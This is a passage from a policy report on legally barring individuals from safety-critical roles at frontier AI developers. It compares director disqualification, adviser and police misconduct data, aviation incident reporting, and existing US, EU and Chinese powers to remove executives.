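| Approving training runs, dangerous tests and releases | Giving the final permission | Research, and preparing work for others to approve | A manager who skipped checks |
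| Access to model weights | Leaking or selling the model | Most management and policy work | An engineer who was careless with security |
| All employment at a frontier developer | Almost any harm from inside such a company | Universities, other technology companies and public bodies | Someone who sold weights or repeatedly faked safety tests |

The second bar fits the head of releases best. It would fail if her deputy signed the approvals and still depended on her for promotion, so the order should also require that her replacement not report to her. Many researchers have to run a model to study it, so a company enforcing a bar on access to weights could let a barred engineer send questions to the model through a system that prevents her from copying the weights.

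The reach of a bar on all employment can change while it is in force, even though such a bar sounds the safest. If the law defines a frontier developer by a fixed amount of computing, as the FRONTIER Act does, more companies will meet the definition as computing gets cheaper. Someone barred from a handful of employers in 2027 might be barred from 50 by 2031 without anyone deciding to make her bar stricter.

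### The small pool of experts

Few people know how to run frontier AI development, so barring one of them could make it less safe. Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC when Musk settled with it, raised a similar concern in *Statement Regarding Agreed Settlements with Elon Musk and Tesla* (2018). He noted that certain individuals' skills and support can matter to a company's future, and that ordinary shareholders may suffer for misconduct they had no part in.

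The objection is serious for some specialists. Suppose only three people at a company can properly judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and each reads 20 reports a month. If the regulator bars one, the other two must read 30 each, and they may start to skim.

The argument that scarce skill should count against a bar is much weaker for a chief executive. Clayton was thinking about shareholders, who benefit if a talented executive makes their company grow faster, but the public may not benefit if she uses that talent to build dangerous models faster. Treating scarce skill as a defence would also protect the people with the most power to do harm, and a company could make an executive harder to remove by never training a deputy.

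A narrow bar addresses most of the remaining concerns. The biology specialist could keep reading reports and advising on them while somebody else decided whether to release the model, so the company would still have her knowledge. That would not be safe if she had lied about results, because her colleagues could not rely on her advice either. In that case, the regulator could delay the next launch until the company found a replacement.

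### When five years is a career

A five-year bar can be close to permanent for an evaluator but only an interruption for a chief executive. Someone barred for five years in October 2021 would have returned in October 2026, having missed the launch of ChatGPT and nearly four years of later developments. An evaluator who spent those years away from AI would have to relearn much of her job. A chief executive would lose less, because the skills of managing people and dealing honestly with regulators change more slowly.

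Rapid change in AI can be a reason for a shorter bar, but if models become more dangerous during a five-year bar, letting a careless person return early also becomes more dangerous. It is usually better to narrow the bar, so that she can keep up with the field through research or supervised work. The reason for the bar matters too. If the regulator barred her because she did not understand a particular kind of test, and developers have since stopped using it, the finding is weak evidence of whether she can do the job now. A finding that she faked test results would still be relevant, even if the test is no longer used.

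Slow proceedings make the problem worse. Westmid collapsed in 1991, and the court did not disqualify its directors until March 1997. The Court of Appeal called such delays "deplorable" and accepted that a judge setting the length of a disqualification can take into account time the director has already spent out of management. An AI statute should give the same credit for an interim suspension.

For carelessness, a bar of one or two years on approving launches would often be enough. The regulator could apply to extend it if it had evidence that the barred person was still a danger. The regulator should have to prove that an extension is needed, because someone who has not been allowed to approve launches has little way of showing that she wouldn't repeat the mistake. For proven dishonesty, a longer bar with a yearly right to apply for permission makes more sense.

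## Evasion, deterrence and other measured effects

Suppose a judge bars an AI developer's head of releases from approving launches for two years. Three months later, a rival hires her as a "launch adviser", and her new manager approves every launch she recommends. The bar protects people only if someone notices the arrangement, can prove it and can impose a penalty.

### Catching a breach

A public register lets an employer find out about a bar before hiring. Companies House, which registers British companies, keeps a searchable list of disqualified directors, and FINRA's BrokerCheck website shows the disciplinary history of American stockbrokers. The reason for a bar can be harder to find. The Insolvency Service's *Director disqualification outcomes* page describes the misconduct in recent British cases, but each entry stays up for only three months, after which an employer has to ask for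 the details.

Some employers do not check an applicant's record. A police department in Independence, Ohio, let officer Tim Loehmann resign after he lost his composure during firearms training and his supervisors concluded that he could not make good decisions under stress. According to Grunwald and Rappaport's *The Wandering Officer*, the Cleveland police hired him without reviewing his personnel file. He later shot and killed Tamir Rice, who was twelve. British finance law tries to prevent such failures by making the employer responsible too. A financial firm must take reasonable care not to let anyone do work that a prohibition order bars them from doing.

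Penalties for people who defy a bar vary a lot. A disqualified British director who runs a company anyway can go to prison for up to two years and is personally liable for debts the company takes on during that time. An American banker who knowingly defies a removal order risks five years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Someone who breaches an FCA prohibition order also commits a crime, but faces only a fine. A prosecutor has to prove any of these breaches beyond reasonable doubt.

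British law also covers nominees, people who hold a post in name while someone else makes the decisions. A manager who follows the instructions of a person she knows to be disqualified can become personally liable for the company's debts. This penalty works well against small companies that fail owing money, but it would hardly worry a manager at a rich AI developer, which can pay its own debts. An AI statute would therefore need a different penalty, such as barring the nominee as well. Investigators would also need evidence of who really made the decisions. A developer could record everyone who commented on a launch before the official approver signed, which would make it fairly easy to spot a "launch adviser" whose advice her manager always took.

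### Counting British bars

Britain disqualified between 1,200 and 1,300 directors a year before the pandemic. The number fell to 972 in 2020/21, according to Webster (2021), in *Insolvency Service Enforcement Outcomes 2020/21*, and was 932 in 2022/23. Mather (2026), in *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us*, gives 1,222 for 2023/24, 1,037 for 2024/25 and 1,158 for 2025/26 after final revisions, with another 182 in April and May 2026. The average ban rose from five and a half years in 2020/21 to 8.4 years in 2023/24, then fell to 8.1.

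The Insolvency Service attributes the fall to 932 disqualifications to the small number of companies that became insolvent during the pandemic and the long time cases take to finish, so the fall does not necessarily mean that directors behaved better. The total also depends on how quickly investigators work. At the end of March 2026 the Insolvency Service had 1,177 company cases under investigation for disqualification, slightly more than it had concluded in the previous year.

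The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) reports an official estimate that disqualifying directors and closing their companies brought economic benefits of more than £50 million in 2024/25. The benefit is harm avoided, and measuring it would require knowing what the same directors would have done without a ban.

The number of people barred would be even less informative in AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator might bar one person in some years and nobody in others. A year without bars could mean that conduct was excellent or that the regulator never looked for misconduct.

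### Advisers who lose one job and find another

Dismissal is the main alternative to a bar, so it helps to know what happens to people after they are dismissed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) followed about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, using employment histories and disclosures from BrokerCheck. It counted six of BrokerCheck's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

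Seven per cent of the advisers had a misconduct record, and between a quarter and a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and the gap remained among advisers working at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time.

Employers were fairly strict. In the year after misconduct, 48 per cent of financial advisers left their jobs, compared with 19 per cent of advisers without recent misconduct. But 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs after misconduct found another in the industry within a year. Of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 52 kept their jobs and 21 moved to another firm, so 73 stayed in the industry. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) puts the figure at roughly 75.

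The firms that hired these advisers tended to employ other people with misconduct records and were less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues found much the same pattern among advisers from firms that had closed, where everyone had to look for work whatever their record.

All this happened even though anyone could look up an adviser's record for free. The researchers suggest that some customers did not know the records existed or could not interpret them, so firms could still profit from advisers whom others had fired. A public register would put even less pressure on an AI developer, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not the developer's customers and cannot protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere.

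Rivalry between developers could make things worse, because a developer that wants to launch faster may want to hire a release manager known for skipping evaluations. *Misconduct and market implications* (Gelman and Shoham, 2026) finds that honest advisers are more likely to leave firms where misconduct rises, and that they go to firms that tolerate less of it. If AI engineers do the same, the most careless developer could gradually lose the people most likely to object to a reckless launch.

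Leaving discipline to employers can also be unfair. After misconduct, 54 per cent of male advisers kept their jobs into the next year, compared with 45 per cent of female advisers, although the women's misconduct was on average less costly. At firms with no female executives, women were 32 percentage points more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct. A regulator could also be biased, but it would at least have to give reasons that a judge could examine.

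Most advisers in this study were not barred, so the results show how weak the alternatives to a bar can be, but not how well a bar works. An AI regulator should also be careful about applying the percentages to AI developers, because America has hundreds of thousands of advisers and thousands of firms. Five frontier developers would probably know a lot about a senior person's reputation before hiring her, although they might not care.

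### Police officers who move on

The police study comes closer to testing a bar, because a local force in Florida can fire an officer and the state can also revoke his certificate. Grunwald and Rappaport examined the records of all 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over three decades. In an average year, about 1,100 officers, or 3 per cent of those serving, were working for a new agency after an earlier one had fired them.

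Fired officers had more trouble finding work than fired advisers. In Florida, 17 per cent of officers who had been fired from their last job found another full-time police job, compared with 39 per cent of departing officers with no firing on their record. The fired officers who found one took almost two years on average. They moved to smaller agencies with less money, though not to more distant ones.

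New employers had good reason to hesitate before hiring officers who had just been fired. These officers were fired from their next job 18.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for experienced officers who had never been fired and 10.5 per cent for rookies. Part of the gap might come from the sort of agency that hires fired officers, or from supervisors watching them more closely. Grunwald and Rappaport tested the first possibility by comparing officers within the same agency, and the gap shrank only slightly.

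They also compared each fired officer with others hired within 50 miles and 90 days of him. The fired officers were fired again 18.6 per cent of the time, and the others were fired 10.8 per cent of the time. If a blanket ban in Florida excluded 100 fired officers and agencies hired people like the comparison group instead, there would be roughly 8 fewer firings, or one fewer for every 13 people excluded. This might still be worthwhile, since one violent officer can do terrible harm, and Connecticut does ban agencies from hiring fired officers. But most of the excluded officers would never have been fired again, which is a good argument for examining each person's conduct before imposing a bar.

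It was difficult to identify the riskiest of these officers from a personnel database. Those who had since left another job voluntarily seemed somewhat safer, but age, education and earlier complaints barely predicted who would fail again. A hearing could examine what the officer did, which the database recorded only in broad categories.

Florida's formal bars appear to have kept decertified officers out of police jobs in the state. As far as Grunwald and Rappaport know, nobody in their data held a police job in Florida after the state had taken away his certificate. One body certifies every officer in Florida, and agencies must check an applicant's past employment, so a bar is hard to evade. A national AI regulator with authority over every frontier developer could probably enforce its bars at least as well within its own borders.

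Police officers can evade a bar much more easily in the United States as a whole. When the study appeared, twenty states could decertify an officer only after a criminal conviction, and five states and the District of Columbia could not decertify officers at all. A national index lets states share their decisions, but some states contribute little to it. AI bars would have the same weakness if California and New York kept separate lists of barred people, especially if New York could list only people whom a jury had convicted.

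### Do bars deter anyone?

A bar could improve safety by keeping dangerous people out or by making everyone else more careful. The police study gives some support to the first idea, because fired officers were riskier than their likely replacements. It did not measure whether other officers behaved better for fear of losing their certificates.

PA Consulting's *Individual Accountability Regimes*, a report for the Swiss government, cites a survey of people subject to Britain's regime for senior financial managers. Of the senior managers who replied, 94 per cent said the regime had brought meaningful improvements in the industry's behaviour, and 83 per cent saw improvement in their own roles and those of their colleagues. Their answers deserve some weight because they know their workplaces well, but they were answering the regulator that supervises them, and a manager might sincerely mistake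 more paperwork for better conduct.

PA Consulting also concludes that broad enforcement powers are an effective deterrent, but it relied on public documents and interviews with executives and did not compare misconduct before and after a regime began. In 2020, Australia's regulator APRA published a review of how three large banks had implemented the country's executive accountability rules. That review does not show whether misconduct fell either, because a bank can assign every responsibility correctly and still treat its customers badly.

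The best-measured change in behaviour comes from publicity. In 2016 the adviser researchers ranked firms by the share of their advisers with misconduct records, and the names of the worst 20 were published (ThinkAdvisor, *Naming and Shaming Discourages Advisor Misconduct*, 2025). Their follow-up, *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024), compared the change at the named firms with the change elsewhere and associated the publicity with about 10 per cent less misconduct. The true effect may be smaller, because firms at the bottom of a ranking are often there partly through bad luck and improve a little anyway. The list also shamed companies rather than individuals, and an executive who fears for her own career might respond more strongly, or might put her effort into hiding misconduct.

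None of this is good causal evidence that bars deter misconduct or make an industry safer. Better evidence should be possible for the accountability regimes, because Britain and Australia both introduced them in stages. Britain covered banks first and most other financial firms three years later. Australia began with its largest banks in 2018 and added smaller ones a year later. Researchers could compare firms that were already covered with similar firms that were not yet covered.

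The regime's effect on Australian banks would be hard to measure. A public inquiry was exposing the banks' misconduct in 2018, so their executives had other reasons to be careful. Financial misconduct also often comes to light years after it happens. The most serious difficulty is that a successful regime might encourage staff to report more problems, which would make the firms look worse just as they were improving.

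### Fear and incident reports

The strongest objection to personal sanctions is that people who fear them stop reporting mistakes. An engineer who discovers that her configuration error briefly gave a model access to the internet may be the only person who knows. If telling the regulator could end her career, she has a powerful reason to fix the error quietly. Engineers at other developers would then never learn to check for it.

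A bar could make people more careful but the industry less safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers have 100 near misses a year and staff report 60 of them. Each of the 40 unreported near misses has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a serious accident later, because nobody fixes the underlying problem. The expected number of serious accidents from unreported near misses is therefore 0.8 a year.

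The government then introduces bars. People take more care, and near misses fall to 80, but staff now report only 40 per cent of them. This leaves 48 unreported, and expected accidents rise to 0.96. But the regulator sees reports fall from 60 to 32 and may announce that the policy is working. If the reporting rate had fallen only to 55 per cent, 36 near misses would have gone unreported and the bars would have improved safety. The argument therefore depends on how many people stay silent, which a regulator cannot easily observe.

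Aviation faced this problem after a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport in December 1974 and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and others have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, generally may not use the reports against the people who wrote them. It can still open a case if it learns of a violation another way. But if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive any fine or suspension, although it can record the violation.

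The protection covers only unintended violations by pilots who have not committed another in the previous five years. It excludes accidents, crimes and conduct that reveals a lack of competence. Under similar rules, the head of releases would qualify if she approved the wrong version of a model by mistake and reported it the next day, but not if she decided to skip an evaluation because she was busy.

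NASA has received more than two million reports, so people evidently trust its voluntary reporting scheme enough to use it. The reports do not prove that the scheme prevents crashes. American flying has become far safer since 1976, but improvements in cockpit warning systems and training may also explain this. Researchers also cannot use the reports to estimate how common a mistake is, because some pilots file often and others never do.

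A 2001 Danish law let air traffic controllers report their errors confidentially and without punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protections may not explain the whole increase. Still, its size suggests that the old system had missed nearly all errors.

An AI reporting scheme would need some changes from the aviation model. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides her among hundreds of thousands of others, but an account of an unusual training failure might point to one team at one company. The body that collects the reports would have to publish general lessons and withhold identifying details, perhaps for months. It should also be separate from the regulator that brings cases, as NASA is from the FAA. The promise of protection should also bind employers, because engineers may fear their bosses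 even when they are protected from the regulator.

Such a scheme lets some careless people avoid a bar by confessing, but this drawback is usually small because the regulator would probably never have heard about many of their mistakes otherwise. A person who hides a serious incident should face a bar for hiding it, so that reporting is clearly the safer choice.

### Moving abroad

A barred person can also leave the country. Australia and New Zealand, which have similar courts and company law, generally honour each other's director bans automatically. European Union rules are weaker. A 2019 directive allows but does not require a member state to refuse a director whom another member has disqualified. An Irish court can disqualify someone because a foreign country has done so, but only if the same conduct would have justified a ban in Ireland.

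Automatic recognition is quick and gives the barred person no time to start work elsewhere, but it also enforces bans that the other country imposed by mistake or for political reasons. If a government barred a researcher for criticising its AI policy, a democratic country should not exclude her too. The Irish approach seems better for AI, provided the court can suspend the barred person from safety-critical roles while it examines the foreign decision.

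Countries can tell each other whom they have barred even if they do not enforce each other's bars. When one EU country forbids a doctor to practise, it must alert the others within three days. An AI regulator could send the same kind of alert, with the reasons for the bar, to every country that hosts a frontier developer.

None of this would stop another country from recruiting a barred person for his skills. An American bar on a leading researcher might help a Chinese developer to recruit him, and he could do more damage there if its safety checks were weaker. It is hard to guess how often this would happen. Florida's fired officers moved no farther than their colleagues, but the data covered only one state, and top AI researchers can find well-paid work on several continents.

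A regulator has some leverage over foreign developers that want to sell in its market, because it could block any model whose launch a barred person had approved, wherever that person was working. The threat would be serious for a company that earned a third of its revenue in that country, but a developer with few customers there could ignore it.

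## Existing powers that reach people in AI companies

A government that wants to remove an AI executive today has to use a law written to protect investors, charities, computer networks or national security. Several of these laws allow a chief executive to be removed without a conviction. They would mostly not apply to a head of releases who approved a launch without reading its evaluation, because that does not involve lying to investors, misusing a charity's money or leaking anything.

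### Officer and director bars

Section 21(d)(2) of America's Securities Exchange Act lets a federal court bar a person, temporarily or permanently, from serving as an officer or director of any company with publicly registered securities. The SEC must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, that she broke the main rule against securities fraud by deceiving investors about something important, either intentionally or (in most courts) recklessly. Her conduct must also demonstrate "unfitness" to serve. Congress changed this from "substantial unfitness" in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron.

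The SEC's definition of an officer includes vice presidents and anyone who does an equivalent job. The head of releases at an AI company might qualify, but an engineer with access to model weights probably would not.

This power reached many more AI executives by the end of 2026 than at the start of the year. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company were already publicly traded. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed in June. Anthropic followed on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, which calls the company the first of the leading model developers to list.

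OpenAI is still private. In June it filed confidentially for a share offering (Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026)). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he believes it will be ready to list in 2027 (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026)).

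An officer bar does not force anyone out of a private company. Elizabeth Holmes's bar did not force her out of Theranos. If a court barred an OpenAI executive tomorrow for deceiving the company's private investors, she could stay in her post until OpenAI went public. OpenAI would then have to either remove her from that post or remain private.

A safety failure becomes securities fraud only when someone misleads investors about it. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The SEC would struggle to bring a case over a promise this general, even if a later launch went badly. It would have to prove that Amodei did not mean the promise when he made it, and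 judges often treat broad assurances as too vague to deceive an investor. It would have a much better case if a listed developer told investors that a safety officer reads every evaluation before launch, and the chief executive knew that nobody did.

The SEC's task is harder when a company has frankly warned investors about a danger. Anthropic's prospectus told investors that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Investors who bought shares after reading that could hardly complain that they hadn't been told. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a security problem as a mere possibility when it had already happened. But a developer that accurately discloses a danger and then accepts it has not committed fraud, however reckless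 it may be towards everyone else. An opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams similarly complains that the SEC can delay a share offering but cannot block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

The SEC has sought officer bars against founders of small AI companies. In June 2024 it sued Ilit Raz, whose start-up Joonko claimed to use AI to help employers find job candidates. It alleged that she had lied to investors about the company's customers and revenue, and it asked the court to bar her. No comparable case over conduct at a frontier developer appears to be public. (Musk's 2018 settlement concerned Tesla.)

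A founder barred from office might still have a good deal of influence. At Anthropic, a company whose members are initially the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A court that barred one founder from office would not automatically take away his part in that vote. However, an independent trust elects and can remove the directors who make up a majority of Anthropic's board. Those directors could presumably dismiss a chief executive for ignoring safety warnings, without having to prove fraud.

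### Removing the leaders of a non-profit

State attorneys general supervise charities and other non-profits, and some can ask a court to remove the people who run them. New York's law on non-profit corporations lets the attorney general seek the removal of a director or officer "for cause". The court can also bar the organisation from reappointing that person for a period the court sets.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, used these powers against Wayne LaPierre, who had led the National Rifle Association (NRA) for three decades. The NRA campaigns for gun rights nationally but is chartered in New York. James sued it in 2020, alleging that LaPierre and other executives had spent its money on themselves, including on private flights. LaPierre resigned in January 2024, just before the trial. In February a jury found that he had breached his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million, of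 which he had already repaid about $1 million. In July Judge Joel Cohen barred him from paid positions at the NRA for ten years.

LaPierre's resignation did not end the case against him, which is useful for any regulator whose targets can afford to resign. But he was barred only from the NRA. If an AI regulator had the same power, an executive it removed from one developer could still run another.

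The case also illustrates the worry about political motives. While campaigning for office in 2018, James had called the NRA a "terrorist organization", and the NRA accused her of punishing it for its views. She tried to dissolve it, but Judge Cohen threw out that part of her case in 2022 and later refused to appoint the outside monitor she wanted. An official who dislikes an organisation can still be right about how its leaders spent its money, and here a jury checked the evidence and a judge limited the remedy.

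### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI and can appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds the models. The foundation is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general supervise it. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), they approved the company's restructuring in October 2025 after more than a year of review, and the non-profit remains under their jurisdiction.

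Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code lets a court remove a charity's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and bar her from re-election for a period. The attorney general, a fellow director or enough of the charity's members can bring the case. The section does not mention officers, so a person removed from the foundation's board could still be chief executive of the company. It is also part of a law written for charities incorporated in California, so the foundation's lawyers could argue that it does not apply to one incorporated in Delaware.

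Delaware's removal statute is narrower. A court can remove a director only if she has been convicted of a felony or found disloyal in an earlier judgment. The court must also find that she acted in bad faith and that removing her is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. The corporation or its stockholders can apply under the statute, but it does not mention the attorney general, who would have to rely on the courts' general authority over charities.

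Whether an unsafe launch could justify removing a director depends on her reasons. The foundation's stated purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and few people in the AI industry owe a legal duty so close to public safety. If a director knew that a model was dangerous and let the company release it to raise revenue, an attorney general could argue that she had betrayed the charity. The case would be weak if she had merely trusted a bad evaluation, because courts give directors a lot of room for honest mistakes of judgement.

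Neither attorney general is known to have asked a court to remove anyone at OpenAI. A former donor came closest to testing whether a court would do so.

### Musk's request to remove OpenAI's leaders

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. On April 7, 2026, less than three weeks before the trial, he told the court that if he won, he would ask it to remove Altman from the non-profit's board and both men as officers of the company. In *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) called removal a common remedy when the people in charge of a charity fail its public mission. He cited two California cases over veterans' charities. In one, a judge removed directors after a jury verdict, and in the other,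 the directors left under a settlement.

OpenAI replied that Musk had no right to seek a director's removal, because he was not a current director, a member or the attorney general, who are the people section 5223 lists. It pointed out that the attorney general had brought both of the cases he cited. It also objected that he had never mentioned removal before that week, so the defendants had no chance to prepare evidence against it.

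The court never settled this dispute because a nine-person advisory jury found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk had three years to bring the claim about the charity and two for unjust enrichment. He testified that Altman's reassurances had kept him from suing earlier. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury concluded he had known about the conduct by 2021.

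The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached any duty (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk called the result a technicality and said he would go to a federal appeals court (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. Even if Musk had won, the case would have revealed little about removing people for unsafe AI work, because the judge had ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

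It makes sense to limit who can ask a court to remove a charity's leaders, because if any former donor could, a developer with enough money could keep its competitors' executives in court for years. Musk owned a competitor of OpenAI, and after the verdict OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that Musk's lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a rival, according to Tom's Hardware. But the limit also protects a charity's leaders from removal whenever the attorney general prefers to leave them alone. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025. That may have been the right decision, but the people whom an unsafe model might harm had no way to challenge it.

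### Europe's temporary ban on chief executives

The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, lets national authorities seek temporary bans on a company's top managers. Under Article 32(5), if warnings and orders fail, the authority can set the company a deadline. If the company misses it, the authority can ask the relevant body or court to ban anyone with managerial responsibility "at chief executive officer or legal representative level" from managing that company until it complies.

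Nobody has to prove that the chief executive caused the weakness or knew about it. Her position and the company's refusal are enough, so this is close to a position-based ground. A blameless person faces less risk than under the American laboratory ban, because she gets a warning first and there is an obvious way for her ban to end. The directive also guarantees a fair trial and the presumption of innocence, which the Strasbourg court did not require for Britain's disqualified directors.

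It is less clear which AI developers the ban covers. It applies to "essential entities", which are mostly large companies in listed sectors. The list includes cloud computing, data centre services and managed IT services, so Google and Microsoft are covered through their cloud businesses, but it does not include developing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic would fall under the directive if selling access to a model counts as cloud computing, which the directive defines as remote, on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. The directive's preamble includes software that customers use over the internet, which supports the argument that they are covered. The counterargument is that a customer who sends a question to Claude is buying an answer and has no control over the computers that produce it. Running a search engine or a social network would not normally bring a developer under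 the ban, because those businesses are on a second list that it does not usually reach.

The ban would apply to whoever runs the legal entity that broke the rules. If that entity is an American developer's Irish subsidiary, the ban could fall on the subsidiary's local head and leave the chief executive in San Francisco in place. The power also depends on national law, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into effect.

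No authority appears to have used the ban against the head of an AI developer. The ban would suit a case where a company refused to protect its model weights or kept testing hacking agents on a badly isolated network. It would not help if a developer guarded a dangerous model perfectly and then deliberately released it.

### China's personal bans

Of these powers, Article 66 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) covers the widest range of companies, because nearly every AI developer handles personal information in its training data or its users' conversations. If a violation is serious, officials at provincial level or above can fine the managers and staff directly responsible up to 1 million yuan each. They can also forbid those people to serve as directors, supervisors, senior managers or personal information protection officers of relevant companies "for a certain period".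 The law does not define the period or list the companies.

The regulator makes this decision without going to court, and the barred person can ask for a review or sue afterwards. China's general law on administrative penalties classes a restriction on employment as a penalty and entitles the person to request a hearing before the regulator imposes it. American and British lawyers have for decades described such restrictions as protective instead.

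Regulators have been more willing to fine executives than to bar them. In July 2022 China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for violations that included collecting too much personal data. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each, but announced no ban on either. There appears to be no public record of a ban on an executive of a leading Chinese AI developer.

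China's Cybersecurity Law bars people from working in network security management or key network operations for five years if the police punish them for breaking into a network, stealing data from one or supplying tools for such attacks. The five-year ban needs no conviction, but a criminal punishment makes it permanent. The law could keep an engineer who stole model weights out of a job guarding them, so it comes closer to naming a safety-critical AI role than any of the American or European powers.

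Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. The article promises support for research and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not provide for banning individuals. Neither of these bans would apply to a Chinese manager who released a dangerous model but protected personal data.

### Export denial orders

The US Commerce Department can deny a person "export privileges" if she breaks the rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. In a civil case, it usually does not have to prove she meant to break them. An administrative law judge hears the evidence, and a senior department official makes the final decision. The department can also issue a temporary order for up to 180 days, without hearing her first, to prevent an imminent violation.

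A person under an export denial order may not take part in exporting anything the export rules cover, and other people may not export to her or on her behalf. An engineer under such an order could not send unpublished model weights to a data centre in another country. She could still train the model in Texas and approve its release to American customers.

The order would disrupt her work more than this suggests, because sharing unpublished source code with a foreign colleague can count as an export even within the same office. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so she might keep her title but be unable to run her team.

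In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, days before companies had to comply. A denial order does not depend on that rule, because it also covers items that normally need no licence. But the Commerce Department can issue one only over an actual or threatened export violation, so it could not use one against someone for faking a safety test. The department does not appear to have issued a denial order against a senior employee of a frontier developer.

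### Security clearances

A security clearance controls access to government secrets. The government can withhold one based only on a prediction about how a person will behave, as the Navy did with Thomas Egan, and officials resolve any doubt against the applicant. AI companies own their model weights, which are not normally classified, so an engineer who loses her clearance can usually keep working with them.

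A chief executive may be more exposed than an engineer to the loss of a security clearance. A company that does classified work needs its own clearance, and the government requires its senior management official to be cleared to the same level. Other directors and officers can often stay by formally giving up access to classified information, but this official cannot. If an AI company depended on defence contracts, officials could revoke its chief executive's clearance and force it to choose between the contracts and the executive, with very little court review. Chris Krebs's departure from SentinelOne shows how quickly someone can lose a job in a dispute over clearances.

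A regulator should be reluctant to use security clearances in place of a bar on safety grounds, because an executive who never learns the real reason for a clearance decision cannot tell whether it was a safety concern or a political grudge.

### Roles and failures

These laws largely do not reach the person who approves launches or the auditor who checks them. Most focus on the people at the top of an organisation or on those who mishandle a particular kind of information, so they usually do not cover carelessness about what a model can do.

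| Power | Safety-critical roles it can reach | Safety failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SEC officer and director bar | Chief executive, board members and some senior release or safety managers at listed companies | Reckless decisions that nobody concealed from investors |
| Removal from a non-profit | Members of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and perhaps officers | Honest mistakes, and everything at developers without a non-profit in charge |
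| NIS2, Article 32(5) | Chief executive of a covered company | Dangerous releases from a secure network, and any failure the company repairs by the deadline |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | Chief executive, directors and senior managers | Any danger unrelated to personal data |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Staff who guard networks and model weights | Careless evaluations and releases |
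| Export denial order | Anyone who sends weights or unpublished technology abroad | Unsafe training, testing and release inside the United States |
| Security clearance | Chief executive of a company with classified contracts, and staff on classified projects | Failures in ordinary commercial work |

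## Proposed licences and bars for AI, with a worked case

Several proposals would create AI licences that a regulator could revoke. Some would license people, while a New York bill would license AI systems. The proposals also differ in whether an executive could lose her job as well as the employee who signed the form.

### Licensing AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argued in 2025 that AI engineering should become a licensed profession, like medicine. To build a commercial AI product, an engineer would need standardised training, proof of competence and a licence from a new federal board. The board would enforce technical and ethical standards. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a professional tribunal, which could end the engineer's career in the field.

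The tribunal would also have milder options. Sharma describes how medical boards can suspend a doctor's licence, limit it to certain work, order more training or monitor the doctor on probation. An AI tribunal with the same powers could stop an engineer from approving releases while letting her continue research.

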